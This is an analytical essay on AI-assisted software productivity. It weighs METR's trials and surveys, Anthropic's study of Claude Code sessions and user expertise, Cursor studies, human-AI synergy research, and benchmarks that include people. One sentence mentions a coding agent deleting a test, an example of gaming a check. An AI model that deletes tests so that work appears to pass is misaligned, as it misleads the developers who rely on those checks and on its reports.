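*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) used data METR had released and found that tasks took 6% less time with AI across the whole sample. The reduction was 12% on tasks where the developer had expected AI to save at least an hour and 5% on the rest. Developers therefore seem to have had some idea of which tasks AI would speed up, even if they overestimated by how much. That supports METR's view that its figures are too low.

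The support is weak, though. TFD gives no margins of error and chose the one-hour cut-off because it produced a larger difference. AI can save an hour only on long tasks, so the pattern may partly reflect task length.

TFD also estimated the effect for each developer and found that the one who gained most took 25% less time with AI. The difference between 6% and 25% is weak evidence of how much the user's skill matters, because each developer contributed only about 14 tasks on average, roughly seven with AI and seven without. If times varied as much as in the first trial, a developer for whom AI made no difference could, by luck, seem to take anything from 48% less time to 91% more. TFD's model allows for this by pulling extreme results towards the average, which makes the 25% more believable than a raw figure would be, though it could still be far off.

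Even a precise figure of 25% wouldn't show that this developer was better at using AI. METR randomly decided whether AI was allowed on each task, so the trial could show whether AI helped a particular person. But METR didn't randomly assign people to projects, so this developer could have had a newer project, better tests or simpler tasks.

To make a rough guess at the effect of selection, TFD assumed that half of the tasks and half of the developers were missing, and that the missing ones resembled those that gained most. This gave an overall speed-up of about 20%. TFD chose assumptions that favour a high number and doesn't offer the result as a best estimate.

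Other METR data suggest much larger differences between people. METR (2026) analysed 5,305 Claude Code sessions by seven of its technical staff in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same work, and METR compared this with the time the person had spent. The ratio of estimated time to time spent ranged from about 1.5 for one employee to 13 for another. The employee with the highest ratio averaged more than two main agents running at once, while the others each averaged between 1.05 and 1.52.

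Operators can learn to run agents in parallel, and a trial that times one task at a time may miss the benefits. But METR treats these figures as rough upper limits, because the language model usually estimated longer times than people did and the sessions included only jobs that staff had chosen to give to Claude Code. In a sample of eight pull requests by one employee, about half of the estimated work was on things that person wouldn't have done without AI.

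### What people say when METR asks them

From February to April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. The median respondent said that AI made their work three times as fast. Three differently worded questions asked how much AI multiplied the *value* of their work, and the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times.

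People can get much faster without producing proportionally more value, because they change what they work on. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who writes four documents and four pull requests in an eight-hour day, spending an hour on each. When AI halves the time for a pull request, she writes four documents and eight pull requests in the same day.

Her old day's work now takes six hours instead of eight, so she does it 33% faster. Her new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI, so she does that 50% faster. The gain in value lies between the two, because the extra pull requests are worth something, but she didn't previously think they were worth four more hours of her time. METR calls the extreme cases "Cadillac tasks", luxuries that people take on only because AI has made them quick. A developer who has an agent build an attractive dashboard in an hour may truthfully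 say that it would have taken her a week, but she would never have spent a week on it.

Even the answers about value may be too high. The respondents thought AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, during METR's first trial. This doesn't directly contradict the trial's result, because the trial had different participants and measured speed rather than value. But METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, reported smaller gains than any other group in the survey. METR leans towards thinking that knowing about the trial made their answers more accurate, though it may have made them too cautious, or their work may suit AI less.

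METR also looked closely at the seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of two and concluded that both were exaggerating. Two others described agents doing things that METR found hard to believe, and one seemed to be producing an impressive amount of work, but not ten times the value. METR couldn't judge the remaining two.

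Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded to the survey, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to do so. About 70% of participants were paid, $200 on average. Most of the results were reasonably consistent, but that doesn't mean they were accurate. Self-reports aren't always the highest estimates, though. In the sessions that METR analysed, staff gave lower estimates of their time savings than the language model did.

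### Newer results

METR has since tried a design that avoids some of these problems. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (Bravansky and Mahamud, 2026) describes a pilot from late November in which everyone had the same task of making a model-training program run faster. Each person had eight hours of active working time and was randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

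Participants in the pilot couldn't hold back tasks, and none had to work without AI. As a result, the pilot can't show how much either model helps compared with working by hand. It also covers only one task, with a result that a computer can measure, and many jobs don't have a result like that.

A much larger study, *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026), found hardly any difference between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, which scores about 11 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro. On 12 June 2026, a US export control directive cut off all access to Fable 5 for 19 days. The study followed 297 developers who had been using it, most of whom switched to Opus 4.8. The share of their pull requests merged within a week was only 1.4 percentage points higher when they had Fable 5 (interval −1.4 to +4.3).

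Hua concludes that higher benchmark scores didn't lead to more finished work. But more than 90% of these developers' pull requests were already being merged, which left little room for improvement. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, developers had merged 95% of their own, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. A merge in these projects therefore mostly means that the developer was satisfied. If a developer had to correct Opus 4.8 five times to get a result that Fable 5 would have produced on the first try, she would have noticed a large difference, but either result would count as one merged pull request.

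Faster coding can also cause delays elsewhere. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 companies and found that agents raised coding productivity more than output. Reviews took longer, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes. A developer who says she writes code much faster could be right even if her company ships only slightly more software.

METR now combines several kinds of evidence. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on employee surveys and data on models, computing power and staffing. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, with a range from 1.1 to 2.9 times. The estimate covers the whole company's progress and doesn't show how much faster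 any one employee works. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

### What a user's impression is worth

A user's estimate that a tool saves her 20% of her time is weak evidence that it saves any. METR knows of only one study that both collected such estimates and measured the same people's results. In that study, METR's own first trial, the average estimate was about 40 percentage points too favourable. Subtracting 40 points from everyone's estimate would be a mistake, because the figure comes from 16 people using early-2025 tools, and nobody knows how large the error is for current agents. Somebody who says that a two-week job took an afternoon is probably right that she saved time, although she may be wrong that the job was worth doing.

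Users are more reliable about what they saw happen than about how their work would have gone without AI. A developer can see for herself that an agent deleted a test, needed six corrections or fixed a bug she had been stuck on for a month. Such reports are also more useful to other people, who can judge whether their own work is similar. In both of Anthropic's episodes of declining quality, users noticed real faults before the company confirmed them.

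A developer who wants to know how much time AI saves her can run a small version of METR's trial. She would list her tasks, estimate how long each will take, flip a coin for each to decide whether to use AI, and record how long each takes. If her times vary as much as those in the first trial, she would need about 13 tasks with AI and 13 without to detect that AI halves her time. To detect a saving of 20%, she would need about 120 of each, or roughly three months of full-time work at two hours a task. She would also have to include the tasks she most dreads doing without AI.

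## User expertise in 400,000 Claude Code sessions, and skill at working with AI

METR's trials had too few developers to show whether some people get more from AI because they use it better. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers far more people, roughly 235,000, who ran about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Sessions went better when the person seemed to understand the task, and it mattered much less whether that person programmed for a living. But Anthropic judged both the person's understanding and the result from the same transcript, so it is hard to tell how much one caused the other.

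### How Anthropic rated the sessions

Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts, and its researchers saw only totals. The study covered only sessions in which a person and Claude took turns, not automated runs.

The model rated each user on a five-point scale from novice to expert, based on how precisely the user framed instructions, what the user asked Claude to check, and which of the two tended to correct the other. The rating applies only to the task at hand. A senior engineer asking a first question about Rust counts as a beginner, while an accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if she can state exactly which rules a script must enforce and notices the month-end case it gets wrong.

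The model also classified each session by whether the user had achieved their goal fully, partly or not at all. Anthropic's strictest measure, *verified success*, also required hard evidence in the transcript, such as passing tests, a commit that matched the work or the user's explicit confirmation. A session can succeed without leaving such evidence, for instance when a user only wants some code explained, so a verified success rate of 30% doesn't mean that the other 70% of sessions failed.

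Experts might get better results just because they choose different tasks. To reduce that problem, Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work, subject, month and estimated value, and separated people in software jobs from everyone else. It estimated value from what similar work costs on a freelance marketplace. It left out the 7.7% of sessions that had no clear goal.

| | Novices | More expert users |
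|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| At least partial success after trouble | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate and above) |
| Abandoned after trouble | 19% | 5–7% (all other levels) |
| Agent actions per prompt | about 5 | about 12 (experts) |
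| Words of output per prompt | about 600 | about 3,200 (experts) |

"Trouble" here means clear evidence of a problem, such as an error, a failed test, repeated attempts at the same thing or a frustrated user. Anthropic counted a troubled session as abandoned if it failed and Claude wrote no code.

Experts ran into trouble less often, and when they did, they were usually doing harder work. The average estimated value of a troubled session roughly doubled from the lowest expertise level to the highest. Anthropic suggests this could explain part of the gap in recovery rates. But harder problems should make recovery less likely, so the figures may well understate how much better experts are at recovering.

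Experts' prompts set off about 140% more actions than novices' prompts, but the two groups were often doing different work. When Anthropic adjusted for the kind of work, its value, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each step up the expertise scale was associated with 9% more actions, or about 41% more over the four steps from novice to expert (1.09⁴). A longer chain of actions isn't always a sign of a skilled user. Claude took the most actions per turn, about 16, in sessions where it also made most of the decisions about what to do.

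### Why knowledge of the problem mattered more than programming

Anthropic could also infer the user's occupation in about 70% of sessions. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. With partial successes included, the figures were 89% and 88%. Each of the ten largest occupational groups came within seven percentage points of software workers, and managers did slightly better than software workers.

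The division of labour in a session helps explain this. On average, the user made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as done. Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write. A programmer's training is most useful for execution decisions, which users now mostly leave to Claude.

Suppose the web shop's accountant asks Claude for a script that adds up the sales tax due each month. She tells it to count each refund in the month when the shop paid it, and to test the script on March, for which she has already calculated a total of $4,310 by hand. If the script prints $4,380, she knows it is wrong and can probably guess that it counted a refund in the wrong month. A programmer who didn't know the rule about refunds could read every line of the script without noticing the mistake.

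Agents also leave behind mistakes that take such knowledge to find. Galiani, López and Sosa (2026), in *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding*, compared agents with chatbots on statistical programming for economics. The agents got rid of almost all the failures in which a script crashes or doesn't return every result, but only about half of those in which it runs and returns a wrong value. An agent can see an error message and respond to it, but noticing a wrong number takes some idea of the right answer.

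Most of the gain in Anthropic's data came between the novice and intermediate levels, probably because a working knowledge of the subject is enough to say what you want and to recognise a result that can't be right. Expert knowledge matters less often. The measure may also understate experts' advantage. Intermediate users' sessions already succeeded at least partly 91% of the time, which left experts little room to do better. Anthropic also compared tasks of similar value, so experts got no credit for taking on more difficult ones.

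The success rates for each occupation are plain averages over whatever tasks people chose to attempt, so the small gap between occupations does not mean that a lawyer can now do a software engineer's job. A lawyer who has Claude write a script to find missing clauses in contracts and an engineer who has it repair a payment system can both succeed nine times out of ten, even though the engineer's task may still be far beyond the lawyer. Lawyers who use a command-line programming tool are also unusual among lawyers.

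### Whether expertise caused the better results

A user's expertise rating depended partly on what they asked Claude to verify. Asking Claude to run the tests can raise the rating, and if the tests pass, they also count as hard evidence of success. Anthropic would therefore have found some connection between expertise and verified success even if experts' work were no better.

That effect alone could produce the gap in verified success. If novices and experts both actually succeeded in half of their sessions, but hard evidence of success appeared in 30% of the novices' successful sessions and 60% of the experts', verified success would be 15% for novices (0.5 × 0.3) and 30% for experts (0.5 × 0.6), about what Anthropic reports. Experts may also confirm success more clearly. Anthropic raises this possibility for managers, who may be more likely to say so when they get what they asked for.

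The looser measure is better evidence because it doesn't require tests, commits or a confirmation. By that measure, 23% of novice sessions failed outright, compared with 8–9% at intermediate level and above. But the same model rated both the user and the result from the same transcript, and a smooth session can make the user's instructions look better than they were. The bias could also run the other way, since pushing back on Claude's work may raise a user's expertise rating while adding to the evidence of failure.

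Other differences between users could explain part of the gap. People who know their project well may have better tests, which make an agent's mistakes easier to find, and may choose better models. Anthropic adjusted for model family when it compared actions per prompt, but it doesn't list the model among its adjustments for the success rates. On Anthropic's chat service, paying users tend to pick Opus, its more capable model, for complex work, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*.

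Anthropic was also studying its own product, and the finding that people can program successfully without a coding background is good for sales. Outsiders can't check the transcripts. But a Claude model that is lenient towards Claude's work would raise everyone's success rate, and wouldn't by itself create a gap between novices and experts. Anthropic acknowledges the study's main weakness, which is that it can't see whether anybody went on to use the code.

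A stronger study could rate expertise from the user's opening request alone, before anything has gone right or wrong, and judge success by whether the code was still in use a month later. It could also compare the same person on familiar and unfamiliar tasks. Until then, it is reasonable to believe that understanding the problem helps, because it is obvious how it could and novices do worse on every measure. But the doubling of verified success is a poor estimate of how much it helps.

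### Experience and the use of agents in Cursor

Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago avoided one of these problems by measuring experience in years of work, which doesn't depend on how a session turned out. His 2025 study covers 86,665 developers at 1,000 organisations that use Cursor. According to a summary in the newsletter Research-Driven Engineering Leadership, *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, developers with 6.6 more years of experience accepted the agent's code at a 6% higher rate. This held after Sarkar controlled for role, seniority and industry.

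The pattern was the opposite with autocomplete, an older tool that suggests code as a developer types. Less experienced developers accepted more of its suggestions. Autocomplete helps with typing and remembering how to write something, which beginners find hardest. With an agent, the developer has to describe a whole piece of work in advance and then judge the result.

Sarkar also looked at 77,024 messages that developers had sent to the agent. For each additional 6.6 years of experience, developers were 1.6 percentage points more likely to ask for a plan before any code and 0.8 points less likely to ask for an explanation of code. People who planned first accepted more of the results. Sarkar thinks programming work may be moving from typing code to instructing agents and evaluating what they produce, according to LeadDev's *New study suggests major productivity boost when using Cursor's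 coding agent* (2025).

These differences are small. If a developer of average experience accepts 50% of the agent's changes, one with 6.6 more years accepts about 53%. Acceptance is also a doubtful measure of success, because people accept bad code when they don't notice its faults. In the same data, designers accepted the agent's code 14% more often than engineers did, but this doesn't show that they are better at programming with agents, since they may ask for simpler things or be less able to find faults. Experienced developers are less likely than designers to miss mistakes, so their higher acceptance rate is stronger evidence of good results, but it isn't conclusive on its own.

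Sarkar also compared 24 organisations that had access to Cursor with eight that did not. Weekly merges rose 39% after Cursor made the agent its default way of generating code, and developers didn't undo significantly more changes. These results are for whole organisations, so they can't show which developers gained most.

### Measuring people alone and with AI

Testing whether working with AI is a separate skill requires comparing the same people's performance with and without AI. Riedl and Weidmann (2026) did this in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, using data from an earlier experiment called ChatBench. The 667 participants answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, drawn from a set of 396. Each person first answered three questions alone. They then answered nine more with either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, assigned at random, and earned ten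 cents for each correct answer.

A simple count of correct answers would be a poor measure of ability, because some people got harder questions than others. Riedl and Weidmann therefore used *item response theory*, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each person and the difficulty of each question at the same time. If *p* is the chance that a person answers correctly, then

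ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = ability − difficulty

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. It rises to 73% when ability is one unit above difficulty, and to 88% at two units. Riedl and Weidmann modeled each person as having two abilities, one for working alone and one for working with AI. Each question has two difficulties as well, since a problem most people can't solve alone may be easy with AI.

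The researchers then checked whether they needed the second ability. Using two abilities per person predicted answers they had held back better than using a single score, by about five standard errors. If the people who are good alone were simply the people who are good with AI, a single score would have predicted those answers just as well.

The correlation between solo and collaborative ability was 0.64 among participants who had answered six questions alone, which gives a better measure of solo ability. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one quantity that the other predicts, so solo ability predicts about 41% of the variation in collaborative ability and leaves 59% unexplained. The 95% interval for the correlation runs from 0.48 to 0.79. At the top of that range, the unexplained share is 1 − 0.79², or 38%, which is why Riedl and Weidmann say that at least 38% of collaborative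 ability isn't predictable from solo ability.

In the full sample, where most people had answered only three questions alone, the correlation was 0.34, which would leave 88% unexplained. The two intervals barely overlap, so the estimate seems to depend a good deal on how well the experiment measured solo ability. Even six multiple-choice questions are very few, and a better test of what people can do alone might raise the correlation further and make the separate skill look smaller.

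People improved by 24 percentage points on average with GPT-4o and by 16 with Llama. Copying Llama's answers would not have produced this gain, because Llama alone got only 39% right, compared with 55.5% for people alone. Participants also improved on questions that the model couldn't solve by itself.

Riedl and Weidmann ran the same analysis on an older experiment in which 1,621 people saw an AI's advice and its explanation but couldn't reply. They did better than people working alone on questions where the AI was right, and worse on every question where it was wrong. Being able to question the AI and argue with it seems to protect people from some of its mistakes, although the two experiments also differed in their tasks and models.

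Adding a person also shrank GPT-4o's lead over Llama, from 32 points to about six. Some of that was unavoidable, because people can ignore a bad assistant. But if they had ignored Llama and copied everything from GPT-4o, the gap would still have been 15.5 points (GPT-4o's 71 minus the 55.5 people scored alone), so they must have got something useful out of Llama. A leaderboard of models working alone would have greatly exaggerated the difference these participants experienced.

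### Working out what the AI knows

Riedl and Weidmann think that part of the second skill is *theory of mind*, which in psychology means the ability to work out what somebody else knows and wants. Here it means judging what the AI knows and can do, and writing to it accordingly. A participant does this when they realise that the model can't see a diagram and type out the lengths of its sides. The web shop's developer does it when she mentions that the accountant files tax by the shop's local time, which the agent couldn't learn from the code.

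The researchers had language models score participants' prompts for signs of this. People with higher scores tended to do better when working with AI, but the scores had no clear link with how well people did alone. The same person also tended to get better replies on questions where their prompts scored higher. A person's experience with chatbots hardly changes from one question to the next, so this result counts against the idea that the scores merely identify heavy chatbot users.

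The link is weak, however. Theory of mind had a correlation of 0.22 with the part of collaborative ability that is separate from solo ability, which accounts for about 5% of the differences between people. The estimate of how much more theory of mind matters with AI than without it was 0.65, but its interval starts at 0.02, just above zero. The theory of mind scores also come from the prompts themselves, and a complete, well-aimed prompt will get a better reply whether its author was thinking about the model's knowledge or just writes clearly by habit. Riedl and Weidmann adjusted for prompt length, readability and spelling, but they say they haven't shown a causal effect.

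Nobody has shown that any of this carries over to coding agents. The questions were multiple-choice, and the models are more than two years old. Participants who were unsure could also fall back on their own answers, while an operator who can't program has no code of their own to compare with the agent's. Collaborative skill could matter more in coding, because a session can last for hours and early misunderstandings affect everything that follows. It could also matter less, because current agents can find much of the information that people used to have to give them. Riedl and Weidmann list software development among the settings that researchers should test next.

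### Whether AI narrows the differences between people

Most of the earlier research suggested that AI helps the least skilled most. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) summarises several of these studies. AI made customer-support workers 14–15% more productive on average, and novices 34% more productive. In field experiments, GitHub's Copilot raised developers' output by 26%, with larger gains for recent hires. More senior developers gained only 8–13%, according to MIT Sloan, although the researchers couldn't see the code to judge its quality. In METR's first trial, too, AI slowed developers down more on the kinds of task they knew best.

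All of those studies of novices tested autocomplete or chatbots. Luu, who uses agents, was surprised to get the opposite impression, that AI multiplies people's productivity more when they are already relatively expert at what they are trying to do. His friend Bittker's explanation is that language models are good at producing counterfeits, which an expert can tell from the real thing.

Anthropic's results seem to support Luu, but they can't settle the question because Anthropic has no record of what its users could have done without Claude. As an invented example, suppose that without AI, novices could complete 5% of a set of jobs and experts 70%. If AI raised those figures to 77% and 92%, the rates of partial success in Anthropic's data, novices would gain 72 points and experts 22. Experts would still be ahead, but the gap would have shrunk from 65 points to 15. With different starting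 figures, experts could gain more than novices.

Riedl and Weidmann do have results for the same people working alone, and they found that AI made solo ability matter less while rewarding skill at collaborating with it. The people who were weakest alone gained most. In a more detailed version of their model, a given advantage in solo ability was worth only 46% as much when people had AI. Skill at collaborating had a substantial separate effect, which was slightly larger on questions that the AI tended to get right. The ranking of participants therefore changed, though the people who did best alone were still likely to stay near the top.

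Riedl and Weidmann say that AI compressed the gap between people by 59%, but that figure is the drop in variance, from 1.39 to 0.58. The standard deviation, which is closer to what most people mean by a gap, fell by about 35%, from 1.18 to 0.76. Part of that reduction also comes from the test, because someone who already gets nearly every question right has little left to gain.

Software has no such ceiling. An agent will probably make results more alike when ten people of varying skill each fix the same small bug. But if they each have a month to build whatever they can, the most skilled can use the agent to attempt things that the others wouldn't know how to ask for or check. A company that studies small assigned tasks could therefore conclude that AI narrows the skill gap, while its engineers see their best colleagues getting further ahead.

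It is less clear which of the two skills Anthropic measured. Anthropic calls its rating domain expertise, but the model based it on how people instructed, checked and corrected Claude, which also reflects skill at working with an agent. An excellent accountant who types vague requests would get a low rating. Luu knew nothing about board-game programs when he started on his Azul player, but the model might have rated him highly because he kept asking for evidence and noticing results that made no sense. To separate knowledge of the subject from skill with the agent, Anthropic would have to test some of its users without Claude first, as the ChatBench experiment did.

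### How long skill with an agent lasts

If working with an agent is a skill, people should get better at it with practice. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that long-standing users were more likely to get a successful response from Claude. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain — America's next class war* (2026), the analysis used more than a million conversations, and people who had used Claude for six months or more had a 10% higher success rate. The Decoder reports that the difference was about five percentage points, or about four after Anthropic adjusted for the tasks and other factors.

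Practice may not explain all of that four-point difference. People who get poor results from Claude are more likely to stop using it, so the users who remain after six months would do better than newcomers even if nobody had learned anything. Another limitation is that Claude judged whether the conversations had succeeded. Following the same users from their first week would better show how much practice helps.

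The simple loop that Luu used in 2024 is now a standard part of coding agents, and he expected most of his newer methods to be available in ready-made products within a couple of months. When he wrote, his main technique was to run large groups of agents under his own scripts, with some agents checking the others. He thought Claude Code's Dynamic Workflows feature already included about half of his techniques, and that the "goal mode" in Codex should in principle cover most of the rest, though it didn't yet work as well.

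Users' knowledge of what a model can do also goes out of date as models improve. *Better AI models enable more ambitious work*, by Melas-Kyriazi, describes a second study by Sarkar, done with Cursor, of developers at 500 companies from July 2025 to March 2026. When better models arrived, developers first used them for more work of the same difficulty, and moved on to more complex tasks only after four to six weeks. Over the whole period, simple requests rose by 22% and complex ones by 68%. Cursor and Sarkar suggest that people need time to discover what a new model can do and that companies need time to reorganise their work around it. An experienced user who learned last year not to trust an agent with a certain kind of job may still not trust it after the agent has become good at that job, a mistake a newcomer wouldn't make.

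Luu expects two habits from the Azul project to outlast any particular workflow: looking for measurements that would reveal a problem, and fixing causes instead of symptoms. Neither depends on a particular model or harness, and he measured things for a living long before coding agents existed. He thinks they will stay useful until an agent, given a description of a difficult problem, can solve it better than he can.

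## Benchmarks that put a person in the loop

If a good result depends partly on the person, a test of the agent alone can't predict it. Wang and colleagues, who include two of SWE-bench's creators, argue that this is now the main weakness of research on coding agents. Agents can usually produce plausible code, so their usefulness is limited by how well people can direct them and check their work. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, agents' patches are consistently longer than the human fixes, which gives a reviewer more to read even when the patch is right.

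They propose scoring agents on four more things, which a tester could apply to the web shop's invoice bug like this:

| Measure | What the tester compares | At the web shop |
|---|---|---|
| Task alignment | What the user meant and what the agent understood | Does the agent plan to use the shop's time zone? |
| Steerability | What the agent does after a correction and what the correction called for | Told halfway through to leave old invoices alone, does it change course? |
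| Verification | The user's verdict on the work and the correct verdict | When the developer approves the fix, is it right? |
| Adaptability | Performance after several sessions and performance at the start | Next month, does it use the shop's time zone without a reminder? |

Ordinary benchmarks don't reward adaptability. SWE-bench contains 850 tasks from Django, but an agent starts each one with no memory of the others.

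Each measure has a formula. Adaptability is Perf(*Cᵏ*) − Perf(*C⁰*), where *C⁰* is the agent at the start and *Cᵏ* is the same agent after *k* sessions. Verification is the expected agreement between the user's verdicts and the correct ones, so an agent can score well without helping the user check anything. If an agent is right 90% of the time and its user approves everything, her verdicts are also right 90% of the time. Suppose another agent is right only 60% of the time, but shows its work so clearly that she catches three-quarters of its mistakes and never rejects a good result. Her verdicts are again right 90% of the time (60% + 30%), so the two agents get the same score. A tester would do better to report how often users catch wrong results.

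The other measures take a lot of human work because someone has to write down what the user meant, or what a perfect response to each correction would have been.

### The case for testing agents alone

Luu's complaint that benchmarks imitate a naive user is about how the tasks are worded. He has given models a series of exercises on measurement and experimental design that he wrote for his blog. When he asks the questions as he would ask a colleague, the models generally do worse than he would expect from a reasonable junior. They do better when he words the questions specifically for them. A model's score on these exercises therefore depends on whether the person asking is a naive user or someone who knows its weaknesses.

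Luu accepts that AI companies need the naive score. A company that tested only with expert prompts could miss a failure that most of its customers run into. The naive score misleads skilled users who are choosing a model only if skill improves results more with some models than with others, and a benchmark with one fixed prompt can't show whether it does.

Another defence of solo benchmarks is that agents increasingly work with nobody watching. Luu's own system turns support tickets into pull requests, and no person gets involved until the review. A solo benchmark is a fair imitation of that job. It is less clear how common such jobs are, since most respondents to Stack Overflow's spring survey said they rarely or never let an agent run on autopilot.

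Wang and colleagues reply that people will still matter even if agents write all the code, because somebody has to decide what the code should do and check that it does. I think they are right, but their argument doesn't support all four measures equally. If people only write the request and judge the result, task alignment and verification matter more than before, and steerability matters less.

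They also answer the objection that researchers should improve models first and leave users to product designers. They point to the step from GPT-3 to ChatGPT, where training on human preferences turned a research model into something people wanted to talk to.

Time and cost are the most practical objections to studies with people, though the cost can be modest. *CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tested 45 people for about $1,800 in payments and $480 in software subscriptions, or less than $13 per attempted task. It paid students $40 each for three to four hours. At the $150 an hour that METR paid experienced developers in its first trial, the payments would have exceeded $20,000. Time is the bigger problem. The study used the models available in July 2025, and much stronger ones were on sale by the time it appeared in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine learning conference.

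### Models and people, apart and together

Luo and colleagues wanted tasks that a person and an agent could solve together but that neither could easily solve alone. They wrote 45 templates, problems with adjustable details such as the amount of data and the story about the company. The templates cover software development, machine learning and data science at three levels of difficulty. An agent running on GPT-4.1 filled in the details to produce individual tasks. Solutions had to pass hidden tests, some of which checked speed and memory use.

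The study had four levels of human involvement:

- **Model alone:** Copilot received the task text, wrote a solution, saw the results of some visible tests and tried again.
- **Model with repairs:** A researcher also fixed faults in the set-up, such as a library that had failed to install or a network port already in use, but gave no hints about the problem.
- **Person alone:** Participants worked without AI.
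- **Person and model:** Participants used Copilot however they liked.

Each participant did two tasks alone and two with Copilot, with up to an hour per task. Copilot used Claude Sonnet 4 for every participant, and these results are for that model. The pass counts shown here match the published percentages.

| Level | Attempts | Passed every test | Average share of tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
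| Model alone | 450 | 3 (0.67%) | 19% |
| Model with repairs | 450 | 13 (2.89%) | 30% |
| Person alone | 90 | 17 (18.89%) | 34% |
| Person and model | 90 | 28 (31.11%) | 50% |

The researchers also tested GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro without participants. None passed more than 0.22% of tasks alone or 2.22% with repairs. The repairs quadrupled Sonnet 4's passes, but it still failed 97% of tasks, so the set-up was not the main reason it failed.

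Participants solved 11 more tasks with Copilot than without it. Passes rose from 11 to 13 on easy tasks, from 4 to 8 on medium ones and from 2 to 7 on hard ones, with 30 attempts in each group. A paired test gave p = 0.00739, which is the exact result if 13 pairs favour Copilot, 2 favour working alone and the rest tie. If each pair is one participant, 30 of the 45 people did equally well either way. The benefit is probably real, but it comes from a small number of people.

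One participant's session shows what the collaboration could look like. The task was a variant of Clickomania, a game in which matching blocks disappear and the blocks above them fall. The instructions didn't specify what happens when a column empties, only that the program should behave like an old prototype. The agent copied the prototype's exhaustive search and ran out of time.

The participant told the agent to ignore that search and remove any matching pair it found. This was still too slow, because the program scanned the whole board after every move. The agent then suggested checking only the rows and columns that had just changed, and wrote about 200 lines of code to do it. The participant found most of the remaining bugs, and the agent fixed them.

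Other pairs failed because the person accepted the agent's misreading of the task, or let it follow a bad approach for more than 40 minutes before checking on it.

Of the 15 best performers, 12 said the AI had suggested a fundamentally different approach, compared with 11 of the other 30. The paper interprets this as a sign that the AI has become a partner in reasoning. The difference could also arise because capable people are better at recognising good suggestions, or because people remember suggestions better when they worked.

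### Why the models scored close to zero

The 0.67% mostly results from how the researchers chose the tasks. They kept a template only if Sonnet 4 solved at most 1 of 20 tasks made from it, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each solved at most 1 of 10. On 42 of the 45 templates in the final set, none of the three models solved any tasks. The researchers then tested the same three models on the benchmark, so their low scores were expected.

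The screening makes sense for the study's purpose, because if the model could do a task alone, a person could pass by pasting in the instructions, and the result would show nothing about collaboration. But because of the screening, the models' score doesn't measure how often agents need help. Suppose researchers collect 1,000 ordinary programming jobs, find that the models solve 955, and build a benchmark from the other 45. The models would score about zero, just as they would if the researchers had started with 50 jobs and the models had solved only five.

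CentaurEval therefore shows that a person and an agent together do better than either alone on some tasks. It doesn't show what share of a developer's work such tasks make up.

The researchers also made the task texts long-winded so that models would find them hard to follow. One of the easy tasks, in its short form, is to count the whole numbers up to a given limit that read the same forwards and backwards in binary, a common type of exercise. Participants may have contributed partly by turning a confusing text back into a clear one. Giving the models the short versions would show how much of the difficulty came from the wording. Participants rated the tasks as realistic, 4.07 out of 5 on average, but they were students and recent graduates with an average age of 21, and many had seen little commercial software.

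The result also doesn't show that any particular task was too hard for a person working alone. People without AI passed 17 times, and no participant tried the same task both with and without it. According to the paper, whether a task needs collaboration also depends on the model. Today's models could probably do many of these tasks unaided, and a new version of the benchmark would need new templates.

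### Language models in the role of the user

Replacing the person with a language model makes a study much cheaper to repeat. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HAS-BENCH*, had GPT-4.1 play the user in 397 tasks, of which 115 involved coding and the rest were jobs such as customer service and bargaining. On the coding tasks, they compared three levels of involvement with GPT-4.1 also playing the agent:

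| Level | Coding tasks solved, out of 115 |
|---|---|
| Agent alone | 45 |
| Agent and simulated user as equal partners | 60 |
| Simulated user volunteers prepared information at a fixed point | 73 |

The rise from 60 to 73 solved tasks is a net change. With the more active user, the pair solved 19 tasks that the equal partners had failed, but failed 6 that they had solved. Adding a partner to the agent also had mixed results. With a partner, the agent solved 24 (34.3%) of the 70 tasks it had failed alone, so it must have failed 9 that it had solved alone for the total to come to 60.

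Wu and colleagues found that the more active user did harm by stepping in too early or by adding redundant or distracting information. But they ran each task only once at each level, and some tasks would have changed from pass to fail on a rerun. A split of 19 to 6 would occur by chance only about once in 70 tries, so the overall gain is probably real, but any one of the six broken tasks could still be due to chance.

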